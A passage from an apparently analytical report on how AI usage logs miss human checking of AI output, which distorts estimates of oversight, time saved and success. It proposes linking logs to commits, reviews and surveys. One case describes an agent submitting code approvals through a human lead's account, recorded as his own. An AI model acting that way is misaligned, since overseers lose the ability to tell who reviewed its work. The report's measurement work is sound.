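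Suppose all users get what they want in 80% of their sessions. Users who ask for tests leave a hard sign of success in 40% of their successful sessions, and other users leave one in 20%. Their rates of verified success will be 32% and 16%. If the model rates the users who ask for tests as more expert, expertise will seem to double the success rate, although both groups succeed equally often.

An overlap of this kind probably doesn't account for the whole gap in verified success, though it could in principle, since these invented rates are close to the real ones. Partial success requires no hard sign, and it still rises from 77% to over 90%. Novices are also more likely to give up without any code, which has little to do with whether they asked for tests. Expertise very likely does help, but the verified rates may exaggerate how much.

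The third signal affects the figures for troubled sessions. If an expert notices that the late-payment function uses the wrong date and complains, the complaint can count as evidence of failure. Once Claude fixes the function, the session looks like a recovery. If a novice misses the same mistake, the session shows no sign of trouble and may count as a success. Novices' troubled sessions would then consist mostly of failures too obvious to miss, which may be harder to recover from.

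The raw gap could also understate experts' advantage, because experts may be recovering from harder problems. Anthropic notes that they run into trouble less often, and it estimates that the work they get stuck on is worth about twice as much as the work the least expert users get stuck on.

Anthropic could test the overlap by rating expertise from only the user's first message, leaving out any request for verification, and seeing how much of the gap remains. Publishing how often users ask Claude to verify something would be even more useful, because that rate would directly measure one kind of visible checking, which the expertise rating mixes with two other things.

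### Whether experienced users watch or check less

The February study found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around 10 sessions.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people oversee the agent. In its view, new users seldom need to interrupt because they approve each step, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. The later experiment with testers strengthens this argument, because people who catch only about one dangerous command in seven lose little protection when they stop approving commands.

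But experienced users could also be checking less. The interruption rate is the product of two quantities:

interruption rate = share of turns watched × share of watched turns that the user interrupts

If new users watch half of all turns and interrupt 10% of those, they interrupt 5% of all turns. If experienced users watch only 30% of turns but interrupt 30% of those, they interrupt 9% of all turns. The interruption rate nearly doubles even though experienced users watch a smaller share of turns. This could happen if they took on harder tasks, on which Claude went wrong more often, and Anthropic acknowledges that harder tasks may explain some of the rise in interruptions.

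Figures from the API point in the same direction but are inconclusive. Some form of human involvement appeared in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical in long tasks, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users. Both explanations are plausible, and neither rules out that people examine less of the work.

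The SWE-chat data offer some support for the more reassuring view. Users objected at about the same rate per turn whether the agent had written nearly all the committed code or none of it, so those who delegated the most hadn't stopped responding. But if the agent wrote more code per turn in the heavily delegated sessions, users made fewer objections per line there.

Fewer human turns in a transcript don't necessarily mean less checking, as Anthropic's (2025) study of its own staff shows. Between February and August 2025, the average number of human turns in a Claude Code transcript fell from 6.2 to 4.1, while the longest chain of actions without human input grew from about 10 to 21. Yet more than half of the 132 engineers and researchers surveyed in August said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work, and they described validating what Claude produced. One estimated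 that their work had shifted by at least 70% toward reviewing and revising code.

The staff answered the survey only once, and under their own names to their employer, so it can't establish whether they checked more or less than in February. It does suggest that much checking continued as the visible interaction shrank. Some companies now plan for people to check the work after agents finish it. Anthropic reports that Nuro, which uses Claude Code for research and engineering, runs agents overnight that return finished pull requests for people to review in the morning. The log would show hours of work without a human, but it may not include the review if that takes place elsewhere.

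The February figures show that many experienced users still watch the agent at least some of the time, since people who have walked away don't interrupt it. That isn't enough to conclude that total checking has held steady.

The August change of default can be used to test Anthropic's explanation. New users on the affected plans no longer approve each step. If people replace approvals with watching, these users should interrupt more often than earlier newcomers did, perhaps in closer to 9% of turns than 5%. If their rate stays at 5%, little has probably replaced the approvals. Auto mode complicates the comparison because it blocks some bad actions before a user would need to step in, so an analyst would have to count those blocks as well. Enterprise customers, for whom auto mode remained optional at first, could serve as a comparison group.

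A provider could ask volunteers to let it record whether the session window was in view and whether they opened the changed files afterward. When nobody interrupts a turn, these records would help distinguish a user who was watching from one who was away, though an open file doesn't prove that anyone read it.

The most direct test would be to plant known mistakes in finished code, as Anthropic planted dangerous commands among the permission prompts. New and experienced users would do the same tasks, with their consent, and researchers would count how many mistakes each group found before accepting the work. This method would capture checks wherever they took place, including on paper. If the true catch rates were 40% and 50%, a study would need about 390 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is fewer people in total than Anthropic hired for its experiment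 on approvals.

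## How unseen checking distorts estimates of time saved and success

Checking takes time, so a log that misses it makes AI look faster than it is. If a manager gets a contract clause from a chatbot in ten minutes and then spends half an hour checking it with her lawyer, the clause has taken forty minutes, but the log covers only the first ten. Anthropic has used logs like this to estimate how much time AI saves, how often it succeeds, and how much it could speed up US economic growth.

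### Two estimates from one transcript

Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) covers 100,000 conversations on Claude.ai. Claude read each transcript and estimated how long the work would take a competent professional without AI and how long the user had spent on it with Claude. By these estimates, the tasks would have taken about 90 minutes on average without AI, and Claude cut that by about 80%. Anthropic calculated from these estimates that if the whole economy adopted current models over ten years, US labor productivity growth would rise by 1.8 percentage points a year, roughly doubling the recent rate.

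Anthropic tested Claude's time estimates on 1,000 software tasks for which developers had recorded the actual time. Claude saw only each task's title and description. Its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the true times, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own forecasts. The gap was wider on a measure that also reflects the size of the differences, with 0.67 for the developers and 0.46 for Claude. Claude overestimated the time for short tasks and underestimated it for long ones.

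This test covers only the estimate of how long a task takes a person to do. Anthropic reports no comparable test of the other estimate, the minutes users spend with Claude, which is the one that should include checking.

Anthropic acknowledges that it can't account for time spent outside the conversation, "including validating the quality or accuracy of Claude's work". But it instructs Claude to allow for some of that time, such as time spent reviewing outputs and, where directly relevant, running code outside the conversation. The 80% figure may therefore already include some checking, but nobody knows how much because Claude can only guess at that time.

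Randomized trials, which time people working with and without AI, have typically found smaller savings. Anthropic lists results of 56%, 40%, 26% and 14%, and some trials in which AI slowed people down. It suggests that the gap may be due to work done outside the chat or to the trials' use of older models. The choice of tasks probably matters too, since people tend to bring Claude the work they expect it to do well.

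### What checking does to an 80% saving

Consider a task that takes 90 minutes by hand and 18 minutes with Claude. If the user then checks the result for *c* minutes outside the chat, the true saving is

time saved = 1 − (18 + *c*) / 90

| Checking outside the chat | Total time with AI | Time saved | Yearly productivity gain if every task were like this |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 minutes | 80% | 1.8 points |
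| 15 minutes | 33 minutes | 63% | 1.1 points |
| 45 minutes | 63 minutes | 30% | 0.4 points |
| 72 minutes | 90 minutes | 0% | 0 |

The last column scales Anthropic's 1.8 points by the logarithm of the speedup, which is how Anthropic adds up gains across tasks. The logarithm is 1.61 for a fivefold speedup (90 minutes to 18) and 1.00 if the user also spends 15 minutes checking. Fifteen minutes of checking per task would therefore remove more than a third of the projected gain.

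People also check work they do by hand. If the lawyer would have spent 15 minutes checking the clause no matter who drafted it, and the 90-minute figure leaves that out, the fair comparison is between 105 minutes and 33, a saving of 69%. Only the *extra* checking that AI output needs reduces the minutes saved. The extra checking could take a long time for someone who doesn't know the subject, and almost none at a firm that already reviews everything.

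Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, tested AI models on office tasks that take experts seven hours on average. They reported review times and estimated the time saved if an expert reviews each draft and redoes the bad ones. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works through their numbers. Experts needed 404 minutes per task in the public part of the test, and GPT-5 produced a draft in about 4.5 minutes, which is 90 times as fast. Reviewing a draft took 109 minutes. With review included, the process is at most 3.6 times as fast as the expert alone, and only 1.1 to 1.4 times as fast if the expert redoes every failed draft from scratch.

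Review took 27% as long as the task. At that rate, reviewing the output of the 90-minute task would take 24 minutes, and the time saved would be 53%. The 109-minute review time is how long experts took to grade outputs for the test, so people reviewing a draft for their own use might be quicker. Newer models should produce fewer drafts that need redoing, but checking a good draft still takes time unless people skip the review.

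### Why the error grows with the stakes

A mistake in a supplier contract does more harm than one in a lunch menu, so a sensible person spends longer checking the contract. Because the transcript doesn't show either check, an estimate of time saved based on it will be too high, especially for tasks where mistakes are serious.

Lijo has a simple model of how long someone should check. A draft contains a serious error with probability *q*. If the error is there, finding it takes κ minutes on average. Fixing it costs *R* minutes, and missing it costs *C* minutes later on. The worker should keep checking until another minute costs more than it is likely to save, which gives

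checking time = κ × ln(*q* × (*C* − *R*) / κ)

or no checking at all if the formula gives a negative number. Take a 10% chance of an error, five minutes to find it and ten to fix it. If a missed error costs an hour, checking isn't worthwhile. If it costs 10 hours, the worker should check for about 12 minutes, and for 100 hours, about 24. Each further tenfold rise in the cost adds another 11 or 12 minutes. When all the checking happens outside the chat, the true saving on the 90-minute task is 80% at the lowest of these stakes, 66% at the next and 53% at the highest, before counting repairs. The log-based estimate is 80% for all three.

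The formula depends on assumptions about how people search for errors, and real checking may not rise so smoothly. Lijo tested part of the model on AI reviewers that could look up each figure in a draft. The reviewers looked up more figures when told that errors were more common, but in 96% of reviews they looked up either none of the figures or all of them. If people behave similarly, the overstatement would jump once the stakes reached a certain level.

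Unseen checking also distorts comparisons between occupations. Anthropic estimates that the legal tasks people bring to Claude would take 1.8 hours by hand, and food preparation tasks about half an hour or less. If Claude cut both times by 80%, but a lawyer then spent 45 minutes reviewing the legal work, the true savings would be 38% for the legal task and still 80% for the food preparation task.

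People who skip the check do save time, but they let mistakes through. Lijo imagines two analysts who receive the same AI draft of a brief that would take 90 minutes without AI. One compares it with the source documents, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and finishes in six. The second analyst does better if only time is measured.

Lijo reanalyzes a trial with a similar result, in which consultants did a task chosen because the AI handled it badly. Those with GPT-4 and some training in prompting took 26 minutes, compared with 38 for those without AI, but only 60% got the right answer, compared with 84.5% of those without AI. By Lijo's calculation, the AI was worth using only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to correct.

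### Success rates as a correction

The January 2026 edition of *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues) addresses the objection that AI saves less time if workers have to validate its output. The researchers had Claude judge from each transcript whether it had completed the task successfully. Claude rated 67% of Claude.ai conversations and 49% of API records as successful. The researchers compared its ratings with a human's on a small set of conversations from users who had given feedback, and tested the classifier for the API on internal and synthetic data. They describe their measures as directionally accurate, not exact.

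They then multiplied the time saving for each task by its success rate. The projected gain fell from 1.8 percentage points a year to 1.2 based on Claude.ai and 1.0 based on the API.

This correction accounts for failed tasks but not for time spent checking. It treats a failed task as if the worker had done it by hand from the start, so it omits the time spent on the failed attempt and on discovering the failure. It also doesn't subtract the time spent checking successful tasks. If Claude succeeded every time, the correction would be zero, even if a lawyer still read every clause.

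For the 90-minute task, a success rate of 67% has the same effect as adding about 13 minutes, whatever the stakes, and brings the saving down to 66%. A worker who checks every draft for 15 minutes and redoes the failed third by hand would do much worse:

average time = 18 + 15 + 0.33 × 90 ≈ 63 minutes

That is a saving of 30%. With 15 minutes of checking and nothing to redo, the saving would be 63%. Many failed drafts need only a repair, so this worker's saving is probably between those two figures. The whole range is below the corrected figure.

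Claude also assigns the success label from a transcript that usually ends before anyone has used the output, so the label misses errors that people find later. If the manager's clause turns out to be unenforceable when the supplier terminates six months later, her conversation still counts as a success. If one in ten of the apparent successes on Claude.ai later went wrong, the true success rate would be about 60%. The label can also miss successes, since a user may take a draft that Claude labeled a failure and finish it in Word.

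As in Claude Code sessions, careful users can make the success rate look worse by reporting faults that others would miss. A rate of 67% could therefore come from careful people using a good model or careless people using a worse one. "Verified success", Anthropic's stricter measure for Claude Code, also relies on evidence from the session.

API records contain even less evidence. Each one is a single prompt and response, so Claude judges the response without seeing any reply to it. Appel and colleagues suggest that success is more common on Claude.ai because people there can clarify and correct as they go. That is plausible, but some of the 18-point gap could also come from judging the two products on different amounts of text.

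### Working time from typed messages

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has tried to measure people's working time from the timing of their messages. In February 2026 it published an analysis of 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff. A model estimated how long an experienced software engineer would have needed for the parts of the work that succeeded. To measure the time staff actually spent, METR divided each day into ten-minute windows and added up those in which the person typed at least one message. Each window counted once, even if the person was using several agents.

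The estimated speedup ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. METR's researcher calls this a "soft upper bound" and believes the real productivity gain was substantially lower.

This measure leaves out time spent reading without typing. If a developer types an instruction at 9:02, reads the resulting code until 9:40 and then types an approval, the method counts two ten-minute windows, or 20 minutes. For a task that would take two hours by hand, it estimates a speedup of 6 when the actual speedup was about 3. The method can also underestimate the speedup, because it counts a whole window for a message that takes two seconds to type.

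Unseen checking affects some people's estimates more than others'. The staff member with the largest speedup, 11.6, had about 11.3 hours of counted time on a typical active day. Even if he had worked 16 hours, his speedup would still be about 8, so unseen checking on the same day can't explain most of it. The staff member with the smallest speedup, 2.1, had only about 1.3 counted hours a day, so one extra hour of unseen review would lower that speedup to roughly 1.2.

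The estimates of time without AI also have problems. METR compared 34 of them with human estimates, and they were typically within a factor of two or three, but usually too high. The model counted a task as successful if the user moved on without complaint. It also assessed each transcript separately, so it missed cases where people undid the work in a later session. Some of the work would never have happened without AI. For one staff member, this work made up about 47% of the estimated time in the sample METR checked. When METR asked several staff how much faster Claude Code had made them, they all gave figures below the model's estimates.

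Timing work directly has also become harder. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that time measurements in METR's latest trial were unreliable for developers who ran several agents at once. More developers also declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, which probably made the measured speedup too low.

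METR has since studied a much larger set of Claude Code conversations from April and May 2026, through Anthropic's research-access pilot. It compared how long tasks took with different models to Claude's estimates of how long they would have taken without AI. Anthropic reports a preliminary finding that newer models save significantly more time than older ones. It also reports that Claude's estimates correlated with developers' actual times in an earlier study. METR was still working on the full write-up at the start of December.

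Comparing models with each other avoids some of these problems, but unseen checking can still distort the comparison. If a task takes 60 minutes in the session with an old model and 30 with a new one, the new model looks twice as fast. If each task also takes 30 minutes of review outside the session, the totals are 90 and 60 minutes, and the new model is only 1.5 times as fast. If people trust the new model more and review its work less, the total time falls further, but they may miss more errors.

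METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that didn't rely on guesses about how long work would take without AI. Researchers randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave everyone eight hours of active working time to make the same AI training script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Reading and testing during those hours presumably counted as working time, and the script's running time was an objective measure of the result. A contract clause is much harder to score this way, because its faults may not be discovered until there is a dispute.

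## Linking logs to code, documents, surveys and workplace records

Researchers can recover some of the checking that a usage log misses by linking it to other records of the same person or work. A code repository may show that a developer deleted the AI's function before committing, and a survey answer may show that a manager took the AI's clause to a lawyer.

| Linked record | What it can reveal about checking | What it still misses |
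|---|---|---|
| Later edits in a code editor | Whether the developer changed or deleted accepted code | Reading that led to no change |
| Commits | Which of the agent's lines the developer kept | Abandoned work, and the reason for keeping a line |
| Pull requests | Comments, approvals and requests for changes | Silent review, and who made the decision |
| Edits to a shared document | Changes to the AI's text | Checks outside the document |
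| Workplace telemetry | Time spent in email and documents | What people read, and how closely |
| Survey answers | Checks made anywhere | Checks that people forget or invent |

### Accepted suggestions in code editors

Researchers were already tracking what happened to AI output after programmers accepted it before coding agents became common, when most AI coding tools suggested the next few lines. In *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022) matched GitHub Copilot's usage data to survey answers from more than 2,000 developers. The software recorded whether each accepted suggestion was still in the file after 30 seconds and after two, five and ten minutes. Developers' reported productivity correlated more closely with how many suggestions they accepted than with how many persisted, though even the strongest correlation was only 0.24.

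Tracking whether users keep the suggestions they accept still corrects a raw acceptance count. *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* (2024) reports that users of a tool for IT automation initially accepted 65.9% of its suggestions. They then deleted or heavily edited about a quarter of those, and excluding them lowers the acceptance rate to 49.1%.

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022) came closer to observing checking directly in *Reading Between the Lines*. They recorded the screens of 21 programmers who used Copilot for tasks of up to 20 minutes, then had each programmer watch the recording and label what they had been doing between recorded events. Verifying suggestions took 22.4% of the time, more than any other activity, while writing new code took 14%. Copilot's telemetry recorded when a suggestion appeared and what the programmer did with it,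 but not what the programmer did between those events. Adding the labels nearly doubled the estimate of the time programmers spent dealing with the AI.

The programmers sometimes accepted a suggestion in order to check it later, perhaps because they wanted to see it in color or with the lines that followed. They later edited 53% of these suggestions, compared with 18% of those they had verified first. The number of edits therefore depends on when people check. A programmer who reads each suggestion carefully and rejects the bad ones will have little left to edit, and could appear less careful than one who accepts everything and repairs it afterward.

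The study included only 21 programmers, 11 of whom had never used Copilot before. Its method is still the most informative one here, because the programmers reported what they had been doing minutes after they did it.

### Which of an agent's lines reach a commit

Baumann and colleagues can see what happened to the code from the sessions in SWE-chat, which Anthropic can't do for its own sessions. The developers in SWE-chat use Entire, a logging tool that ties each saved transcript to a commit. The researchers replay every change the agent made to a file, in order, tag each line as the agent's or already there, and compare the result with what the developer committed.

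Of the lines that agents wrote, 59.4% reached a commit. Agents overwrote about 8%, and users deleted about 30%. The committed share rises to 65.4% if the count excludes lines that the agent replaced before the user decided about them. Anyone quoting a survival rate should say whether it includes those lines.

A deleted line is better evidence that somebody looked at the result than a surviving line is. The deletions also seem to be real. The researchers checked 100 of them by hand, and in 92 the code didn't reappear in the commit in any form. But a user can delete a whole file because the program crashed, without reading any of it.

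Baumann and colleagues warn that code may also survive because users scrutinize it less. Where agents wrote more than 99% of the committed code, 65.0% of the agents' lines survived, compared with 55.9% where people and agents both contributed. An automated scanner found 0.47 new security problems per 1,000 lines in the commits that agents wrote almost entirely, and 0.15 in the mixed ones. Users who read the code less carefully would keep more of it and commit more flaws, but the two groups of commits probably also came from different kinds of software, and a scanner detects only certain flaws.

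The dataset leaves out sessions that developers abandoned, because a log enters it only when the developer commits something. If abandoned sessions had produced a fifth of all agent-written lines, the true survival rate would be about 48%. The researchers could also match sessions to commits unambiguously in only 47.7% of cases.

Survival rose from 44.3% in the April 2026 release to 59.4% in September. Over the same months the collection grew from 205 repositories to 707, and Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 69%. Better agents, less demanding users or the new mix of projects could each explain the rise.

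*AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) fills part of the gap left by abandoned work. GitHub publicly displays the logs of agents that run on its servers for public projects, so the researchers could collect 635,886 sessions, including failed ones, without asking developers to install anything. They linked the sessions to pull requests but didn't collect commits, so tracing individual lines, as in SWE-chat, would require more data. Nearly all the sessions come from GitHub's own agent.

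However, the triggers of these sessions are useful evidence, because 12.8% of the sessions began when someone mentioned the agent in a pull request review. In those cases, the outcome of a check made outside the session came back into the log as a new instruction. This happens only when the reviewer wants something done, since a reviewer who approves the code has no reason to start another session.

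### Reviews and approvals

Code review should be the easiest kind of checking to count because it happens on platforms that record it. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had opened in popular projects. They found no recorded review for 61% of them, reviews by AI alone for 23%, and some human participation in 16%.

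*When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) appears to cover the same pull requests and reports that projects merged 71.5% of them. If people visibly took part in reviewing 16%, projects must have merged at least 55% of all the pull requests with no human review on record, which is more than three-quarters of those they merged.

Someone may still have read this code because, as Duma and colleagues warn, a maintainer can inspect a pull request without leaving a comment. The check may also come earlier. The median decision on pull requests from OpenAI's Codex took less than an hour, which may reflect how people use Codex. According to Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, developers review its work before they open the pull request. Any review recorded in the pull request is then a second one.

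In projects that had pull requests from both agents and humans, people visibly took part in reviewing 30.1% of those from agents and 30.8% of those from humans. Low recorded review was therefore normal in these projects, whoever wrote the code. But about 26% of people's comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI, such as telling it to fix a test, compared with under 2% on humans' pull requests. Another 66% of the comments on agents' pull requests counted as human review, but that category included "thanks" and "lgtm" (looks good to me).

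As with other edits, a lack of revisions before merging doesn't show whether anyone checked the code. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that projects accepted agent-written and human-written pull requests without revision at similar rates, and took this as a sign that the agents' code was trusted and adequate. Pull requests merged without being read would also show no revisions.

Trends in review are also hard to interpret. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 toward about 14% in early 2026, roughly the rate for human pull requests. That suggests people began to treat agents' work more like their colleagues' work. But the researchers also found that agents' pull requests get more independent review than human ones if the developer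 who gave the agent its task counts as an independent reviewer, and less if that developer counts as the author.

*Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) shows that a recorded approval proves little about whether anyone checked the code. Manji, the technical lead of a London fintech startup, linked the company's GitHub records to saved Claude Code transcripts and a short survey of its two other engineers. Early on, 127 of 391 merges had an approval from someone other than the author. After the company enforced a rule requiring one, all 263 merges into the main version of the code had it, so someone counting only approvals would conclude that every one of those merges had been reviewed.

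The transcripts showed that for 71 of the 263 merges (27%), the only valid approval was one that an agent had submitted through Manji's account. But GitHub recorded each as an ordinary approval by Manji, the technical lead. Some of these approvals passed on a decision Manji had made, while others left the decision to the agent. No record distinguishes the two, and Manji couldn't tell them apart afterward.

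The other 192 merges had an approval from an engineer's account, but how carefully an engineer checked them is uncertain too. One engineer said that review agents read the changes, ran the tests and drafted the review, while the engineer read "a good part of the diff, but not every line" and decided whether the findings were valid. The same engineer said that re-approving an unchanged diff after a routine update took almost no effort, but GitHub counts the new approval like any other. Both engineers said that review mattered most when they tested a change against something outside the code, such as real data. The survey had only two respondents, so it can't show how common these habits are, but it provided details that neither GitHub nor the transcripts had recorded.

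The same practice could explain some of the improvement that Agarwal and colleagues found. If agents increasingly submit reviews from people's accounts, the share of pull requests recorded as having no human review will fall even if people read no more than before.

### Reversals and changes after merging

A revert undoes a commit, often because someone has found a fault in it. According to *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), developers reverted 1.1% of Claude Code's commits and 1.6% of human ones in the same projects. This could mean that Claude's commits were better, but the rate depends on two things:

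revert rate = share of commits with a serious fault × share of those faults that someone finds and reverts

The revert rates are consistent with at least two explanations. If 4% of the commits in both groups were seriously faulty, developers caught 40% of the faults in human commits and about 28% of those in Claude's. If they instead caught 40% of the faults in both groups, 4% of human commits but only 2.75% of Claude's were seriously faulty.

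Rahman and colleagues found that agents' code overall lasted longer than human code, despite a common worry that it is disposable. They followed 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests until the end of 2025. With each pull request weighted equally, developers had changed or deleted 34.5% of human lines, 24.1% of lines from assistants that a developer supervises, such as Copilot and Codex, and 38.0% of lines from Devin, a more autonomous agent. Within the same projects, lines from all the agents together had a hazard ratio of 0.83, meaning that at any given time an untouched agent line was about 17% less likely to be changed than an untouched human one.

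If every line counts equally, a few very large pull requests dominate the result and the difference is no longer statistically significant. A follow-up, *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), shows that such figures also depend heavily on which files are counted. Including third-party and machine-generated files raised the share of lines attributed to humans that had changed from 30.1% to 50.3%.

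The survival of code after merging is weak evidence about whether anyone checked it. Rahman and colleagues found that a file's size and recent activity predicted changes to its agent-written code better than the code itself did. A line in a rarely edited file can survive for years without anyone having read it.

### Edits to documents and time at work

Most office work has no equivalent of a commit history that outsiders can examine, so researchers have built platforms to record one. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2026) randomly assigned 2,234 people to work with either another person or an AI agent on advertisements for a think tank's report. Their platform logged every message, keystroke, scroll and edit to the shared text, with nearly 1.9 million edits in all.

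The teams with an AI made 73% fewer direct edits to the ad copy and sent 56% more messages. Human raters also judged their text to be better. They may have edited less because the AI's copy needed less fixing, because they asked the AI to make the changes, or because they read it less carefully. The edit count alone can't show which explanation is right.

The platform's other records could help show whether people read the ads before submitting them. The AI could do almost everything a person could except submit an ad, so a person always took the last step. If someone submitted an ad two seconds after the AI's final edit, they would not have read its final form, whereas a developer who accepts code within seconds may still read it later. A long gap is less informative, because the person may have been doing something else. The setting also excluded the checks that matter most for the supplier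 contract, because the participants had no lawyer to ask and little to lose from a bad ad.

Trials in real workplaces have the opposite strengths. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), 66 large firms gave Microsoft 365 Copilot to a random half of 7,137 workers. Microsoft's telemetry recorded how long both halves spent in email, meetings and documents. Workers who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks spent 3.6 fewer hours a week on email, a cut of 31%. There was also suggestive evidence that they finished documents 5–25% faster.

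These figures include time spent on AI output outside the chat, which estimates from chat transcripts leave out. If a worker gets a draft from Copilot and spends ten minutes reading it in Word, those ten minutes count as time in Word. Random assignment also allows a comparison with people who didn't have the tool, instead of relying on a model's estimate of how long the work would have taken. The trial ran in 2023 and 2024, though, so the effect sizes are weak evidence about current tools.

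The telemetry can't distinguish checking AI output from other uses of that time, because the researchers saw none of the content. It starts counting email time when a worker opens a message and stops after a gap of about 15 minutes, so the total includes some time when the worker wasn't reading.

A fall in reading time could mean less checking. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a Microsoft report, found that Copilot users spent 18% less time reading email, partly because they opened fewer messages. Microsoft suggests that Copilot's summaries may explain some of this. If so, some workers relied on summaries without checking them against the emails. Microsoft takes users' faster replies as a sign of effective sorting, not inattention, which is plausible for most email. It could test this by measuring how often people open the original message after reading its summary, and whether they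 do so more often when the message is from a client or a lawyer.

### Asking the people behind the logs

A survey can capture checks that no software records. Anthropic already has most of what such a survey would need. It launched its Economic Index Survey in April 2026 and linked the answers to respondents' use of Claude from mid-May to early June. It randomly sampled up to 20 sessions per person and excluded anyone with fewer than five, which left about 9,700 people.

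The published results cover how much of their work people think AI can do, what they expect for their jobs, and whether AI has made them faster or taught them anything, but not whether they check Claude's output. Anthropic could use this sample to compare the checking visible in its logs with what people say they do, but it hasn't reported that comparison.

A survey could easily ask about general habits ("How often do you check Claude's work?"), but the answers would be hard to compare with a small sample of logs. Suppose a respondent visibly checks in 9% of her sessions. If the sample includes 20 of her sessions, there is a 15% chance that none of them shows a check, and with five sessions the chance is 62%. Many people who do check in the chat would look as if they never did, so the link between their answers and their logs would appear weaker than it is.

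It would be better to ask about one particular conversation, chosen at random and recent enough to remember. The provider could show the respondent the draft clause and ask whether she used it, whether she checked it first, and how. Her answers would supply this information when the conversation doesn't include it. Researchers could then estimate the share of *used* outputs that someone had checked, which is almost completely uncertain from the log alone. Anthropic would have to reorder its study to do this, since it launched the survey before the sessions took place.

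Respondents may still exaggerate, and they may differ from people who don't answer. Anthropic's linked sample is 12% women, and about 30% of the respondents work in computing or mathematics. Asking *how* someone checked should reduce exaggeration a little, because "I sent it to our lawyer on Tuesday" is harder to make up than "yes".

### Employer and government records

An employer could confirm that answer. It may already hold the versions of the contract, the manager's email to the lawyer, and the message that sent the contract to the supplier. Together with the chat log, these records would show that she asked for advice and changed two words, but not whether she read the clause. Companies have their own reasons to link such records, as Manji's did when it prepared for a security audit. That study also shows that an employer can hold both the approvals and the transcripts and still not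 know who made a decision.

Government records are less direct evidence of checking. Anthropic expects Claude's effects to show up in employment and productivity figures as much as in its usage logs, but those figures can't show whether anyone reviewed a document. Records of errors would be more relevant. Tax questions to Claude peaked just before the US filing deadline in April 2026, at eight times their average daily share in May. With permission, a study could link Claude's logs to a tax authority's records of returns that people later had to correct, and test whether people who questioned Claude's answers filed more accurate returns. It couldn't count the people who checked, because a correct return may only mean that Claude was right. Privacy would also limit any such link.

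### Observing a random subsample

None of these links shows what share of AI output people check, but together they suggest how a study could measure it. Researchers would directly observe whether people checked the output in a small random sample of cases, then use the results to correct a classifier that has labeled a much larger set of logs.

Rahman and colleagues used a similar method to check whether agents had made the changes in pull requests attributed to them. Their dataset made these attributions automatically, so they drew 325 pull requests at random and inspected the history of each. Agents had made all the substantive changes in 67% of them, people and agents had both contributed in 22%, and people had made all the changes in 6%. The rest were unclear. A second person labeled 100 of the same pull requests and agreed closely with the first (kappa 0.85). Because the sample was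 random, the 67% applies to the whole dataset, with a margin of error of about five percentage points.

For checking, suppose a classifier finds it in 40% of 100,000 conversations. Researchers observe 500 of the conversations, chosen at random, along with the work that follows. In those 500 the classifier reports checking in 41%, but the people actually checked in 62%. The classifier is therefore 21 points too low, and the corrected estimate is

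checking rate = 40% + (62% − 41%) = 61%

Survey statisticians call this a difference estimator. The earlier correction for classifier errors could recover only what a careful reader would see in the transcript. This one also covers checks that left no trace there, because its reference data come from observing people rather than rereading their chats.

The margin of error depends on how often the classifier is wrong in each direction. A gap of 21 points could arise if 26% of the 500 cases were checks that the classifier missed and 5% were false alarms. The margin at 95% confidence is then

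1.96 × √[(0.26 + 0.05 − 0.21²) / 500] ≈ 4.5 points

The estimate is uncertain mainly because the classifier disagrees with some of the 500 observations. Error from the 100,000 labels adds almost nothing to that uncertainty.

In this example, the 500 observed cases alone give an estimate of 62% with a margin of error of 4.3 points, slightly smaller than the margin of the corrected estimate. The classifier misses so many checks that, at full weight, its labels add more noise than information. Reducing their weight to about 0.44, the best value here, gives an estimate of just under 62% with a margin of 3.8 points. At that weight, the 100,000 labeled conversations improve precision as much as observing roughly 120 more people would. The labels would help far more in a product whose log captured most of the checking.

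The 500 cases are also enough only for an overall estimate. If 25 of them involve legal documents, the corrected estimate for legal work would have a margin of error of about 20 points. Researchers interested in contracts should observe more of them, then reduce their weight in the overall estimate to match their true share. Applying the overall 21-point correction to legal work would assume that the same fraction of checking appears in the chat for legal work as for other tasks.

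To observe whether people check AI output, researchers could adapt the method of Mozannar and colleagues. They would recruit a random sample of users, record each person's screen during an AI task and the work that followed, and have the person label the recording soon afterward. They would need to decide in advance what counts as a check, and to ask about phone calls and paper, which a screen recording doesn't show. They would also need to observe for long enough to include late checks, since a manager who asks her lawyer about an AI answer may not hear back until two days after the chat.

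### Consent, and people who know they are watched

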